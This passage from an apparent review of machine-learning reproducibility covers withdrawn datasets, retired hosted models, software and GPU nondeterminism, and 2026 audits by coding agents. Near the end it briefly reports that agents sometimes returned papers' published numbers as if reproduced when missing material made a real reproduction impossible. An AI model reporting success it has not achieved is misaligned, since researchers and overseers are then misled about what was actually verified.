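On 29 June 2020, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology withdrew 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of photographs from the internet. Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane had found racist and misogynistic labels in it. The photographs were only 32 by 32 pixels, and the dataset's creators said that inspecting them by hand could not guarantee the removal of all offensive images. They asked other researchers to stop using the collection and delete their copies. Anyone who kept a copy can repeat an old experiment only by ignoring that request. CIFAR-10, a labelled selection from the same collection, remains available, so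 results on it can still be checked.

A cleaned dataset can replace a withdrawn one, but the data are no longer the same. The German non-profit LAION took down LAION-5B in December 2023, after Stanford researchers found links in it to child sexual abuse material, and published a cleaned version in August 2024. LAION-5B contained 5.85 billion image addresses with captions, not the images themselves. Even before the withdrawal, two teams that downloaded the images a year apart would have obtained different data, because websites regularly remove pictures.

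Hosted models create a similar dependence on their providers, because the models run on the provider's computers and researchers never receive the weights. On 20 March 2023, OpenAI announced that it would end access to Codex, its model for writing programs, three days later. After researchers objected, it kept Codex available to those who applied for research access. In January 2024 it shut down text-davinci-003 and several other older language models. Researchers who rerun an experiment with the recommended replacement are testing a different model, so a different score would not show that the original result was wrong.

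If the original researchers saved every prompt and answer, a reader can still recompute the score and check the marking for mistakes. Without access to the model, however, nobody can find out how much the answers would have varied on a second attempt, or whether a small change to the prompts would have altered the result. With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, researchers can keep a copy and run these tests after the provider stops offering it.

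## Code that survives but no longer runs

Readers who obtain the original code may still be unable to run it, because other people keep changing every part of the environment it depends on after the authors publish. An old program may fail to start, or run and produce a different number. It may also produce the published number by luck, which a reader can easily mistake for a successful reproduction.

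### Three outcomes from one short program

Benureau and Rougier (2017), in *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate*, wrote a short Python program that simulates a random walk. It starts at 0, moves one step up or down at random ten times, and prints each position. The program ran under Python 2 but fails to start under Python 3, which changed two of the commands it uses.

Benureau and Rougier replaced those commands and fixed the seed at 1. Repeated runs on one computer then gave the same result, but the random walk still depended on the version of Python because its random-number code had changed between versions 3.2 and 3.3.

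| Python version | Positions with seed 1 |
|---|---|
| 2.7 to 3.2 | −1, 0, 1, 0, −1, −2, −1, 0, −1, −2 |
| 3.3 to 3.6 | −1, −2, −1, −2, −1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 |

If a paper reported only the final position, two versions of Python taking unrelated random steps would end in the same place 17.6% of the time (184,756/1,048,576). All ten positions would agree one time in 1,024. A single summary number, such as a rounded accuracy, is therefore much easier to match by accident than a detailed output.

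A reader can also match an earlier output by searching for a random seed that reproduces it. Benureau and Rougier's first program had no fixed seed, but they found that seed 11235813 makes Python 2.7 reproduce the walk it had printed, even though the original run had not used that seed. This search is easy for a walk of ten steps and impractical for one of 100.

### How each layer ages

The first problem is often with the packages a program imports. Python's standard installer, pip, reads a list of packages, usually from a *requirements.txt* file. If the list names a package without a version, pip installs the newest compatible release, regardless of which version the authors used. The program stops with an error if it calls a function that the new release no longer contains.

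A changed default gives no such warning. In 2019 the developers of scikit-learn, a library of classic machine-learning methods, raised the default number of trees in a random forest from 10 to 100. An older program that relied on the default now trains ten times as many trees, and its score will probably change.

Updates can also change the results of arithmetic. Computers round the result of each calculation, so the order of additions can affect the total. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Blum and Schenkel describe how NumPy, Python's main library for numerical work, switched to pairwise summation, which splits a list in two and adds the halves separately. After the change, NumPy's dot product of (a₁, a₂) and (b₁, b₂) could differ from a₁b₁ + a₂b₂. Adding two products takes only one addition, so the way the library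 rounds the products may also have contributed.

The Python version matters as well, but pip cannot change it. Anaconda, a Python distribution, can install a chosen Python version along with the packages. A reader with only a requirements file may install every listed package and still run them under the wrong version of Python.

Many packages also contain code in C or a similar language, which needs a separate compiled build for each operating system and often for each Python release. If pip finds no ready-made build, it tries to compile the package on the reader's computer, which may lack a suitable compiler. Wolter and Veeramacheneni (2025) point out in *More Rigorous Software Engineering Would Improve Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* that conda, Anaconda's installer, avoids this step by delivering compiled files.

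To run on NVIDIA GPUs, TensorFlow depends on CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU programs, and cuDNN, its library of neural-network operations. *Problems and Opportunities in Training Deep Learning Software Systems* (Pham, Qian and colleagues, 2020) lists the versions that TensorFlow supports. TensorFlow 1.12 works with CUDA 9.0, but 1.14 needs CUDA 10.0. A reader who wants to run the code from two papers of the same period may have to install both versions of CUDA.

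The driver, through which the operating system controls the GPU, usually supports programs built for older versions of CUDA but not for newer ones. A harder problem is that older versions of CUDA may not support newer GPUs. CUDA 11, released in 2020, was the first version to support NVIDIA's Ampere generation, but the official TensorFlow 1.14 was built for CUDA 10.0. A reader with only a newer GPU may have to find a rebuilt copy of TensorFlow, borrow an older GPU, train slowly on a CPU or rewrite the program for a later release. Benureau and Rougier warn that any change to old code could alter what it computes, and they think recreating the old environment is often simpler.

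### What authors record about the environment

To recreate an environment, a reader needs to know what it contained. Blum and Schenkel searched 151,759 GitHub repositories linked to computer-science papers for files that describe the environment, such as package lists or instructions for building a container. They found at least one such file in 70,741 repositories (46.6%). Only 87% of the repositories contained Python code, so the share among Python projects could be as high as 54%. Files for building containers appeared in 7.1% of all repositories.

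Many of these files leave out versions. The table shows how many of the package lists for each installer gave them.

| Versions in the file | pip (82,225 files) | Anaconda (11,523 files) |
|---|---|---|
| For every package | 42.9% | 59.7% |
| For some packages | 31.8% | 34.9% |
| For none | 18.4% | 2.8% |

Most of the remaining files were invalid or empty, or listed no packages directly. At most 27.8% of the repositories have a list with complete versions, assuming each such list belongs to a different repository. Some of those lists would still be inadequate, because pip accepts ranges such as "4.31 or later" as well as exact versions. Another 7.4% of pip files install packages directly from GitHub or another web address, and 2.0% install them from a folder on the author's computer.

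Blum and Schenkel found no version in 30.1% of the entries for NumPy, SciPy and pandas, although they had expected authors to be especially careful with numerical packages, where a small update can change results. Yet 98.5% of the entries for certifi, a list of security certificates, had a version, even though certificates expire and few people would deliberately keep old ones. This is probably because many complete lists come from a command that records everything installed, while authors who write a list by hand name only the packages they remember and often omit the versions.

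Wolter and Veeramacheneni recommend the one-line command *pip freeze* and its conda equivalent. They found that 39.2% of 1,008 repositories linked from papers at the 2024 ICML machine-learning conference had a requirements file or the conda equivalent in the main folder. They examined the repositories in 2025, so some authors may have added or removed files after publication.

More authors appear to be leaving installation instructions with their code. Blum and Schenkel report that the ratio of pip files to repositories rose from 20% in 2015 to more than 50% in recent years, though one repository can contain several of these files. They did not run any of the code, and they ignored compilers and GPUs, so their figures don't measure how many of the instructions work.

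### Why identical runs differ on a GPU

Results can vary between runs even when the environment is unchanged. A GPU runs many threads (parallel streams of calculation) at once. When several threads add numbers to the same place in memory, the order of the additions can vary between runs, and a different order can produce a different rounding error.

Pham's team describe two further causes. TensorFlow and similar libraries prepare training data in several parallel processes, which may finish in a different order each time, changing the order of the examples. They also time several versions of each cuDNN operation on first use and keep the fastest, which may differ between runs. Fixing the seed does not control any of these.

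Such small differences can grow during training. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) summarises an experiment by Summers and Dinneen, who changed a single weight by the smallest amount the computer could represent. The trained networks differed substantially in performance, and every source of randomness had a similar effect.

Pham's team trained six image classifiers with 11 combinations of TensorFlow, CUDA and cuDNN versions on the same type of GPU. For each combination, they trained every classifier 16 times without fixing the seeds and 16 times with fixed seeds. The table gives the largest accuracy gap, in percentage points, between the best and worst of 16 runs.

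| Network | Seeds free | Seeds fixed |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet1 | 10.8 | 0.1 |
| LeNet4 | 10.6 | 0.5 |
| LeNet5 | 90.4 | 1.2 |
| ResNet38 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| ResNet56 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| WRN-28-10 | 2.8 | 2.9 |

Fixing the seeds removed most of the variation in the three small LeNet networks, including LeNet5, whose wide range came from four runs that barely learned. It made little difference to the larger networks. With fixed seeds, WRN-28-10 ranged from 77.3% to 80.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. The table reports the worst combination for each network, so these are extreme cases. The standard deviation for WRN-28-10 was about 0.7 points.

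The variation was much larger within single categories. In the same 16 runs of WRN-28-10, accuracy on photographs of camels ranged from 38.1% to 90.5%, although the test data contained only 21 of them. The time ResNet56 took to reach its best checkpoint also varied, from 2,986 to 7,324 seconds with fixed seeds.

In a survey of 901 researchers and practitioners by Pham's team, 83.8% did not know, or were not sure, that software and hardware alone could cause results to vary between identical training runs. The team also found that only 19.5% of 225 papers that trained and tested networks had repeated identical runs to measure this variation.

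Researchers can remove much of the variation, but their programs then run more slowly. TensorFlow 1.14 has a setting that excludes the cuDNN operations whose results vary, and a program can load its data in a single process. Running everything on one processor thread would remove the variation completely, but Pham's team estimate that many networks would then take months or years to train. Zhuang and colleagues, cited by Coakley and Gundersen, concluded that controlling only one part of the system does little to reduce the overall variation.

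A deterministic program can still give a different result on another computer. In *Examining the Effect of Implementation Factors on Deep Learning Reproducibility*, Coakley, Kirkpatrick and Gundersen made three small example programs deterministic and ran each one five times on 13 kinds of processor and GPU in each of four software environments, for 780 runs. A program that recognises handwritten digits always scored above 99%. The scores of the other two, which judged film reviews and detected credit-card fraud, each varied by more than six percentage points between environments.

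Part of that variation came from a bug in an old version of cuDNN, which made the film-review program give different results from run to run on GPUs in the official TensorFlow environments. NVIDIA had fixed the bug in June 2021, but the TensorFlow team still included the old version in an environment released in July 2022. The researchers found the bug only because they compared several environments.

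In the earlier formula, Y = μ + D + ε, a change that affects only rounding adds to ε, much as a new seed does. A changed default or a bug belongs to D because it can shift the average. A reader whose score drops after a library update therefore needs to run both versions several times to tell whether the drop comes from D or ε.

A small number of repeats may still miss rare bad runs. Coakley and Gundersen trained 186 combinations of network and task with 100 seeds each. The scores often did not follow a normal distribution, especially for networks that forecast time series, which also produced nearly three times as many unusually poor runs as image classifiers. The acceptance range that Wang's team calculates from five runs may therefore be too narrow for time-series networks.

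### Large studies of notebooks and scripts

Several teams have run thousands of published programs automatically to see how many still work. Much of this research concerns Jupyter notebooks, documents that combine text, code and the code's output. *Computational reproducibility of Jupyter notebooks from biomedical publications* (Samuel and Mietchen, 2022) started with 9,625 notebooks linked to biomedical papers.

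| Stage | Notebooks left |
|---|---|
| Written in Python | 8,160 |
| Required packages declared in a standard file | 4,169 |
| All declared packages could be installed | 2,684 |
| Ran without an error | 396 |
| Gave the same results as the original | 245 |

Only 9.1% of the notebooks whose packages installed successfully gave the original results. Most of the others stopped with an error. Of the notebooks that ran to the end, 62% gave the original results and the rest gave different output.

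The success rate also depends on the order in which researchers run a notebook's sections, or cells. They can run cells in any order, and the saved file may not show which order produced the results. Pimentel and colleagues studied 1.4 million notebooks from GitHub and found that about 4% gave the original results. Accounts of how many ran at all differ, with *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* (2026) giving 24% and *Similarity-Based Assessment of Computational Reproducibility in Jupyter Notebooks* (2025) giving 20%. According to the 2025 paper, Pimentel's team later raised the share with matching results from 4.90% to 15.04% by trying different cell orders.

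Other failures come from missing files and packages. *Are the Majority of Public Computational Notebooks Pathologically Non-Executable?* (2025) classified as restorable 78.7% of the 34,659 notebooks that did not run. During the repairs, 5,970 notebooks failed because a package could not be found, for reasons that included outdated packages and changed installation procedures. Another 4,546 failed because a data file was missing. The researchers used a language model to invent replacement data for these notebooks, which let more of the code run. Running code on invented data can show whether it works but cannot reproduce the original result.

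The main study of scripts in R, a language for statistics, is *A large-scale study on research code quality and execution* by Trisovic, Lau and colleagues (2022). They collected 9,078 R files from the Harvard Dataverse, an online archive of research data. Of the files that finished running, 74% failed with an error. Published accounts of the study contradict each other. Raff and colleagues write that 74% of the code ran without issue, while *A Study of Scientific Computational Notebook Quality* reports that only 2% of the files were executable at first.

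Trisovic's team also ran the files after an automatic clean-up that removed file paths specific to the author's computer and added commands to install missing libraries. The last column of the table combines the two attempts.

| Outcome | Original code | After clean-up | Both attempts combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran without error | 952 | 1,472 | 1,581 |
| Stopped with an error | 2,878 | 2,223 | 1,238 |
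| Exceeded the time limit | 3,829 | 3,719 | 5,790 |
| Success rate, leaving out time-outs | 25% | 40% | 56% |

Most of the rise in the success rate from 40% to 56% came from files that moved from errors to time-outs, which the calculation leaves out. Combining the attempts added only 109 working files. The study's abstract gives 56% as the failure rate after the clean-up, but the table implies 60%, so the abstract probably reports the combined success rate by mistake.

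Trisovic's team tried each file in three versions of R, released in 2015, 2019 and 2020, and counted it as successful if it ran in any of them. The 2019 version worked best for papers of every year. The team found no clear link between a file's age and the version of R that suited it, possibly because every version of R installs the newest version of each library.

Running without an error is only a first step towards reproducing a result. Trisovic's team compared output with published results for three of the 127 datasets in which every file worked. In the first dataset, two logs were almost identical to the originals, and the third log differed in some decimal places. In the other two datasets, the scripts printed numbers but could not produce the figures in the test environment. The team regards a successful run as a good sign of reproducibility, but three datasets are too few to show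 how reliable that sign is.

### Rerunning code after ten years

Automatic tests record a failure even when a person might be able to repair the program. ReScience's *Ten Years Reproducibility Challenge* instead invited scientists to rerun the code behind articles they had published before 2010. They could enter only their own code and had to change it as little as possible. The organisers expected most entrants to fail.

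Most of the published reports describe success. ReScience C, the journal that ran the challenge, lists 22 reports and marks two as failed reproductions. It classes four others as replications, a term it normally uses when the software is newly written, so those may not show that the old code still ran.

The entrants were not a random sample. In his blog post *ten year reproducibility challenge*, Karl Broman (2020) explains that he chose his 2003 genetics paper partly because its analyses were compact and quick to run. By August 2020, researchers had proposed to rerun 43 articles. If every proposal without a published report had failed, the success rate would be about 47% instead of 91%.

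ReScience suggested several ways to bring old programs back. Entrants could look for lost source code in Software Heritage or in the Internet Archive's copies of old web pages. They could rebuild an old system from the archives of Debian, a free operating system, which hold releases since 1998 and daily snapshots since 2005. They could also use Guix, a tool for installing exact combinations of software. For the oldest material, the organisers pointed to floppy-disk readers and to the National Museum of Computing, which keeps historic computers working.

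Thirteen of the 22 reports concern programs in C, Fortran or R, and only one concerns a program in Python. This may reflect which languages scientists used before 2010 more than which last longest, and both failed reproductions involved Fortran. The reports are also weak evidence of how well today's neural-network code will last. Most of the old programs did not need a GPU, whereas a neural-network program from 2019 may need a particular CUDA version and a GPU that supports it. Readers can get the old software from an archive but still have to find a compatible GPU.

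## How often published results can be reproduced

Estimates of how often other people can reproduce a published machine-learning result range from under 10% to over 80%. To get these estimates, some researchers reimplemented methods from the paper, others ran the authors' code, and one team inferred a rate from documentation without running anything.

Surveys of researchers do not give a reproduction rate either. Hicsonmez and colleagues cite a survey of about 1,600 scientists from many fields, more than 70% of whom had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment. A single failure puts a scientist in that group, so even if nine attempts in ten succeeded, 72% of scientists who had made 12 attempts would have failed at least once.

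### One researcher and 255 papers

Between 2012 and 2017, Edward Raff tried to reimplement 255 papers without looking at the original code. The papers dated from 1984 to 2017, and each proposed at least one new method. He reported success with 162 of them, or 63.5%, in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019).

Raff counted a paper as a success if his own program confirmed at least 75% of its claims. For comparisons between methods, he required 90% of the rankings to match, so a method that a paper placed first on 90% of tasks had to come first on at least 81%. If a paper claimed a 700-fold speed-up and he measured 300-fold, he accepted the claim because both figures have the same order of magnitude. As a last resort, he accepted scores within 10% of the published ones. That margin is generous for a mature benchmark, since 10% of an accuracy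 of 76% is 7.6 points, more than the range of published ResNet-50 accuracies on ImageNet.

Raff also recorded 26 features of each paper and tested which were associated with successful reproduction. Ten were, including whether the authors answered his emails. The table shows the other nine.

| Feature | How it related to success |
|---|---|
| Readability, measured by how often he had to read the paper before he could write the program | He reproduced every paper that he needed to read only once |
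| Hyperparameters | Papers that gave them did better |
| Tables per page | Papers with more tables did better |
| Equations per page | Papers with more equations did worse |
| Pseudocode (an outline of a program in words and symbols) | Very detailed outlines did well, and so did papers with none; terse lists of steps did badly |
| Emphasis | Papers that were mainly theoretical did worse than those with an empirical side |
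| Difficulty of the algorithm | Harder algorithms did worse |
| Topic | Deep learning did better than expected; he reproduced no papers on fairness or Bayesian methods |
| Computing power needed | He reproduced no paper that needed a cluster of computers |

Readability had the strongest relationship with success, but the measure is partly circular. Raff scored it by how many times he read a paper while trying to reproduce it, so a paper he struggled to implement would tend to score as hard to read.

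The year of publication made no detectable difference to whether Raff could reproduce a paper. He wrote each program from scratch with current libraries, so the broken packages and dead links that stop old code from running did not affect his results. Releasing code also made no detectable difference, but he never used the released code, and releasing it does not make a paper's text any clearer.

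Several choices probably raised the success rate. Many of the attempts were for JSAT, a machine-learning library that Raff was writing, and he began with widely used algorithms that others had already reimplemented and explained in lecture notes. He also left out any paper whose code he had looked at before succeeding. If he sometimes turned to the code because he was stuck, this removed difficult papers from the sample. Raff acknowledges that someone with a different background might find different papers easy.

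His longest successful attempt took four and a half years, on and off, which led him to doubt that papers divide neatly into reproducible and irreproducible. He proposed using survival analysis, which medical statisticians use to study the time until an event such as death, to study the time until a paper is first reproduced. If nobody has reproduced a paper after a year, the analysis treats the time required as longer than a year instead of recording a permanent failure.

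Suppose a researcher attempts ten papers, reproduces four in the first month and then abandons two. Over the next five months, the researcher reproduces two of the remaining four. The simple success rate is 60%. In a survival analysis, 60% of the papers are still unreproduced after the first month, and so are half of those still under study after the sixth. That leaves 0.6 × 0.5 = 30%, so the estimated chance of success within six months is 70%. This assumes that the abandoned papers were no harder than the others, which is doubtful, since people tend to give up on the hardest ones.

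### Estimates from documentation

Odd Erik Gundersen and Sigbjørn Kjensmo studied reproducibility in 2018 by checking what papers documented. They took a random sample of 400 papers published between 2013 and 2016 at AAAI and IJCAI, two general conferences on artificial intelligence, and checked each by hand for 20 items, such as whether it described the training data and named the software. Raff gives their reproducibility figure as 26% and points out that they calculated it from the documentation without knowing whether the items they chose affected anyone's chance of reproducing a result. The 26% therefore measures documentation and doesn't conflict with Raff's 63.5%.

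Gundersen and other colleagues tested the connection in 2025 by trying to reproduce highly cited studies. They started with 30 studies and reported results for 22. They reproduced six of the seven that shared both code and data (86%), and five of the 15 that shared only data (33%). By Fisher's exact test, a standard check for small samples, a gap at least this wide would appear about 6% of the time if code made no difference. Researchers who shared code may also have been more careful in other ways.

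Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (*The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, 2026) used these two rates to estimate reproducibility for a whole field. They had language models read 56,800 papers published between 2014 and 2024 at five conferences (AAAI, ICLR, ICML, IJCAI and NeurIPS), and kept the 52,328 that reported experiments. The models looked for seven kinds of information, including code, open datasets, hardware and software versions. The researchers developed the prompts on the 400 papers that Gundersen and Kjensmo had labelled, then checked a random 160 of the new papers by hand.

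| Share of papers with experiments | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Link to code | 13% | 69% |
| Use open datasets | 68% | 91% |
| Both code and open datasets | 11% | 64% |
| Neither | 29% | 4% |
| Document at least five of the seven items | 8% | 43% |
| Estimated reproducibility | 28% | 64% |

The last row comes from a weighted sum:

estimated rate = 86% × (share with code and open data) + 33% × (share with open data only)

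For 2024, when 27% of papers used open data but shared no code, this gives 0.86 × 64% + 0.33 × 27% = 64%. The percentages are shares of all papers, including those with private data, which add nothing to the sum. When only papers with open data are counted, the same calculation gives a rise from 42% to 70%.

The 2024 estimate depends heavily on the 86% rate, which comes from seven studies and has a 95% confidence interval of 49% to 97%. The interval for the 33% rate is 15% to 58%. The estimate would range from 35% with both rates at the bottom of their intervals to 78% with both at the top. Coakley and colleagues call their estimate highly uncertain.

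The method also assumes that the two rates stayed constant, so the whole rise comes from more sharing. A paper counts as sharing code if its text mentions a link, even if the link is dead or the repository holds only part of the program. The code behind seven highly cited studies may well be better than that of an ordinary paper, in which case the estimate is too high.

### Trends in code sharing

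The growth in code sharing seems to have stopped. Hicsonmez and colleagues examined papers accepted from 2021 to 2025 at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and the computer-vision conferences CVPR and ICCV. The share with public code fell in 2025 at all five, and had been falling since 2023 at CVPR and ICLR. The share with downloadable weights also fell, but less sharply.

Coakley and colleagues' data end in 2024, before the 2025 fall, but they show that growth had already slowed. At ICLR, the share of papers with code rose by almost five percentage points a year until 2021 and was flat from 2022 to 2024. Part of the 2025 fall may be temporary, because some authors release code months after publication, but late releases are a weaker explanation for a decline that began in 2023. A shift towards theory does not explain the decline, since Hicsonmez's team found that topics needing experiments made up a growing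 share of the papers.

Authors seem to have some incentive to share their code. In the same study, papers with public code had more than twice as many citations on average as papers without it. The team notes that this is only a correlation, and well-known groups may be both more likely to release code and more likely to be cited.

Company involvement does not clearly reduce documentation. Coakley and colleagues compared academic papers with papers that had at least one industry author, for each documentation item, conference and year. The industry papers did better in 200 comparisons and the academic papers in 177, a difference consistent with chance. Academic papers led until 2017, and industry papers have led since 2018. The industry share of papers has declined since its peak between 2018 and 2021, so companies may now publish mainly work they are willing to document.

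Code sharing is much rarer outside the main conferences. *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research* (2026) covers 3,967 articles that cite TRIPOD, a reporting guideline for medical prediction models, or its update for machine learning. In 2016, 4.5% of the articles shared code (two of 44), compared with 14.5% in 2024 (119 of 820). Of the articles that cited the update, 29.2% shared code, compared with 11.4% of those that cited the original.

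### Audits by coding agents

In 2026 several groups checked papers with coding agents, language models that can read files, write programs and run them with little supervision. An agent can work through far more papers than a person, although people still have to check its conclusions.

In *Evaluating the evidence trace of NeurIPS 2025 contributions with agentic code auditing*, Iversen, Nasri and colleagues built AuditOwl and applied it to 100 randomly chosen papers with experiments. The system's agent reads a paper and its repository and looks for the code that produced each result. AuditOwl retrieved code for 87 of the papers, but it found code for every result that it traced in only eight.

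The 8% measures whether the released code is complete, which AuditOwl could check without rerunning the experiments. A paper fails this test if the script for one column of one table is missing. If each result independently had a 90% chance of having its code included, only 12% of papers with 20 results would pass.

AuditOwl also raised 609 discrepancies in the 87 papers, with a median of seven per paper, and rated 388 of them high or medium severity. Most concerned incomplete code or differences between the code and the paper's description. Eleven machine-learning researchers reviewed 120 of these findings and judged 1.7% incorrect and 10% either incorrect or trivial. Because they reviewed only problems the system had raised, their results can't show how many it missed.

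Hugging Face and AlphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers, organised *Reproducing ICML 2026*, an open challenge that ran from 15 July to 2 August. Participants chose a paper, used coding agents to check its claims and published a log of what they found, which an automated judge assessed. Verified claims counted towards a leaderboard.

According to a summary of Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML*, 1,221 participants produced 6,816 logs on 2,226 papers, about three per paper. The logs covered 35,908 claims, about 16 per paper.

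| Outcome | Papers | Share of 2,226 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one verified claim | about 1,135 | 51% |
| Full reproduction | 266 | 12% |
| At least one false or contested claim | about 512 | 23% |
| Conflicting results from different teams | 242 | 11% |

Participants found some real problems, including a flawed theorem about robustness, a program whose loss function differed from the one in the paper, and an evaluation distorted by padding tokens, the filler that programs add to make texts equally long. Some authors confirmed the findings and began corrections. Other apparent refutations proved wrong on review.

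### An audit of the most selective papers

SAI, a paper-reviewing company, audited all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at ICML 2026, about 0.7% of the 23,918 submissions. Its system downloads the code, models and data, runs the experiments and compares the output with the paper. Chenhao Tan, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, is one of the company's founders. SAI sells an alternative to ordinary peer review, so it has a commercial interest in showing that peer review misses problems.

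*OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology news outlet 机器之心, reports that 104 of the 168 papers had public code and that SAI completed audits of 105, but does not explain the extra paper. The system reproduced more than 40% of the claims in 34 papers and more than 80% in only eight.

Another Chinese article, *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026), reports the same two counts, but for 92 papers with at least five verifiable claims. The difference matters little, since eight papers are 7.6% of 105 and 8.7% of 92. Counting all 168 papers would reduce the share to 4.8%, but would treat every paper without usable code as a failure.

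SAI reproduced 28% to 30% of the claims in the median paper. When it left out experiments that did not run, stopped early or needed more hardware than it had, the median rose to 42% to 50%. A large part of the shortfall therefore came from unfinished experiments, which give little evidence about whether the published numbers were right.

Other problems came from the authors' materials. Four papers relied on models that their providers had since withdrawn. The main advantage claimed in one paper was that its method trained only 0.77% of a model's weights, but the released checkpoint had 6.31% of its weights trained. Another paper reported a table of scores from a judge model, but its repository contained neither the judge nor a script to calculate the scores.

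### Results chosen for working code

The highest rate from the 2026 checks comes from papers that had already passed several filters. Wang and colleagues began with 742 papers from ICML 2026 that the organisers had marked as "spotlights". Only 241 had code and were not purely theoretical. The team drew 50 of these at random and kept 36, after dropping six because code or other material was unavailable, four because they needed too much computing and four because they relied on models that were not publicly available.

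They selected 1,463 measurements from the main tables of these papers, all scores of the authors' own methods. Five people tried to reproduce each one separately, with help from coding agents.

| Outcome | Measurements | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published score compatible, repeats close together | 701 | 47.9% |
| Published score compatible, repeats more spread out | 328 | 22.4% |
| Experiment ran, but the score did not match | 183 | 12.5% |
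| Missing material, broken dependencies or faulty code | 186 | 12.7% |
| Too much computing or restricted access | 65 | 4.4% |

The two compatible groups together make up 70.3% of the total. Among experiments that ran to the end, 85% of the published scores were compatible, meaning they fell within the team's acceptance range. That range widens as the five repeats vary more, which makes agreement easier to reach. In the second group, the gap between the best and worst repeats was more than 10% of the published score.

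Of the 1,029 compatible measurements, 398 involved evaluating a model without training it, so they did not test whether the training could be reproduced.

### The cost of rerunning a paper

SAI estimated the cost of rerunning each of the 105 papers in full at Google Cloud's ordinary public prices. 机器之心 reports a median of about $8,900. Seventeen papers would cost more than $100,000 each, and the most expensive nearly $2.2 million. These figures imply an average of more than $35,000, so a few very large experiments account for much of the total cost.

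Laboratories with their own GPUs or discounted contracts would pay less, and a reader checking one table would need to rerun only some of the experiments. Testing for random variation would raise the cost. Five complete reruns of the median paper, matching the five repeats Wang's team made for each measurement, would cost about $44,500.

Participants in the ICML challenge had far less to spend. Hugging Face offered $20 in GPU credit, about 0.2% of SAI's median, to the first 750 people who joined and applied. Some participants presumably also used their own hardware. Many tested the claims at a reduced scale, which Abid names as one of the main reasons for inconclusive results. A small test can miss a real effect or a real failure. For some claims, counterexamples appeared only in longer runs.

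### Why the rates differ so much

The next table compares the studies. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, one of the studies included, Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026) checked the figures and tables of all 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference.

| Study | Sample | What counted as success | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raff | 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 | One person's new program confirmed at least 75% of claims | 63.5% |
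| Gundersen and colleagues, 2025 | 22 highly cited studies | The same conclusions | 50% |
| Coakley and colleagues | Papers with experiments at five conferences | None tested; estimated from shared code and data | 64% for 2024 |
| Iversen and colleagues | 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025 | Code found for every traced result | 8% |
| Hugging Face challenge | 2,226 papers from ICML 2026 | Full reproduction, as assessed by an automated judge | 12% |
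| SAI | 92 or 105 oral papers from ICML 2026 | More than 80% of claims | 8% or 9% |
| Wang and colleagues | 1,463 measurements from 36 ICML 2026 papers | Published score within the range from five repeats | 70.3% |
| Dong and colleagues | 133 figures and tables from 36 papers | Successful check by an agent | 36% |

Much of the spread in reported reproducibility rates comes from whether studies count claims or papers. Suppose every paper made five claims and each claim had a 70% chance of holding up, independently of the rest. About 17% of papers would count as reproducible if all five claims had to hold up, and about 84% would if three were enough.

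| Rule for calling a paper reproducible | Share of papers that pass |
|---|---|
| At least one claim holds | 99.8% |
| More than 40% of claims hold (three of five) | 84% |
| At least 75% hold (four of five) | 53% |
| More than 80% hold (all five) | 17% |

Real failures cluster, because one missing file can make every claim in a paper impossible to reproduce. Clustering increases both the share of papers in which every claim holds and the share in which none does, so the actual gap between the rules should be narrower. Even so, rates of 70% per measurement and 17% per paper could describe the same set of experiments.

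The selection of papers matters as much. Before counting, Wang's team removed most of the papers that would have failed for lack of code. The rate would have been about 51% if the 14 papers dropped from its random sample of 50 had counted as failures and had contained as many measurements, on average, as the others. Raff chose papers that interested him, and the challenge participants could choose papers that looked easy. Prestige does not seem to help much, since SAI's sample was the most selective and had one of the lowest rates.

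The time allowed also affects how many papers are reproduced. Raff counted a success that took more than four years. The agents that Wang's team tested had 24 hours per paper, and the whole ICML challenge lasted 19 days. Someone with more time would reproduce some of the papers that these projects recorded as failures.

Automated checkers add their own errors, in both directions. Wang and colleagues gave four agents the original code for the 1,029 measurements that people had already reproduced. The agents reproduced 76.4% of them on average, with a gap of 21.6 percentage points between the best and worst models. An audit using one agent could therefore miss about a quarter of the results that a person would confirm. If that held for the team's whole sample, an agent working alone would have put the reproduction rate at about 54% instead of 70.3%.

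Agents also report success when they have not reproduced a result. Dong and colleagues cite tests on social-science papers in which agents sometimes returned the published numbers even though missing material made a real reproduction impossible. Checkers can also make mistakes when looking for errors in papers. The organisers of the ICML challenge withdrew one verdict that a paper was incorrect after finding that the reproduction had compared running times in different units. 程 reports that 83.2% of the errors flagged by a GPT-5-based checker, which searches papers for objective mistakes without running their code, were real, but that the checker missed about 40% of the real errors.

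Reproducibility checks often fail for reasons other than an author's mistake. At STAI-X, authors first filled in a form stating which results their code could reproduce, how long each would take and which data they could not share. The agent then attempted 133 figures and tables, and 85 of the checks failed. In 68 of those cases, the agent judged that the authors had nothing to fix, since a paper may, for example, use private medical records or need more computing than the conference could provide. Three of the 48 successful checks still revealed something that needed clarification or repair, such as code that ran but did not match the paper's description.

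## Recovering a result when details are missing

A reader may be able to recover a result even when some of what the experiment needs is missing. The most efficient way is to collect every setting that someone wrote down, ask the authors for the rest, and search by experiment only for what remains. Each setting found in writing makes the search several times smaller.

### Settings in papers, code and checkpoints

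A paper often exists as a preprint, a conference paper and a journal article, and these versions can describe different experiments. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) reimplemented it for Go in *ELF OpenGo*. They report that the December 2017 version of the AlphaZero paper used the same rule for choosing which moves to explore as the program's predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, while the 2018 journal article suggested a different form of the rule, a discrepancy that someone who read only one version would miss.

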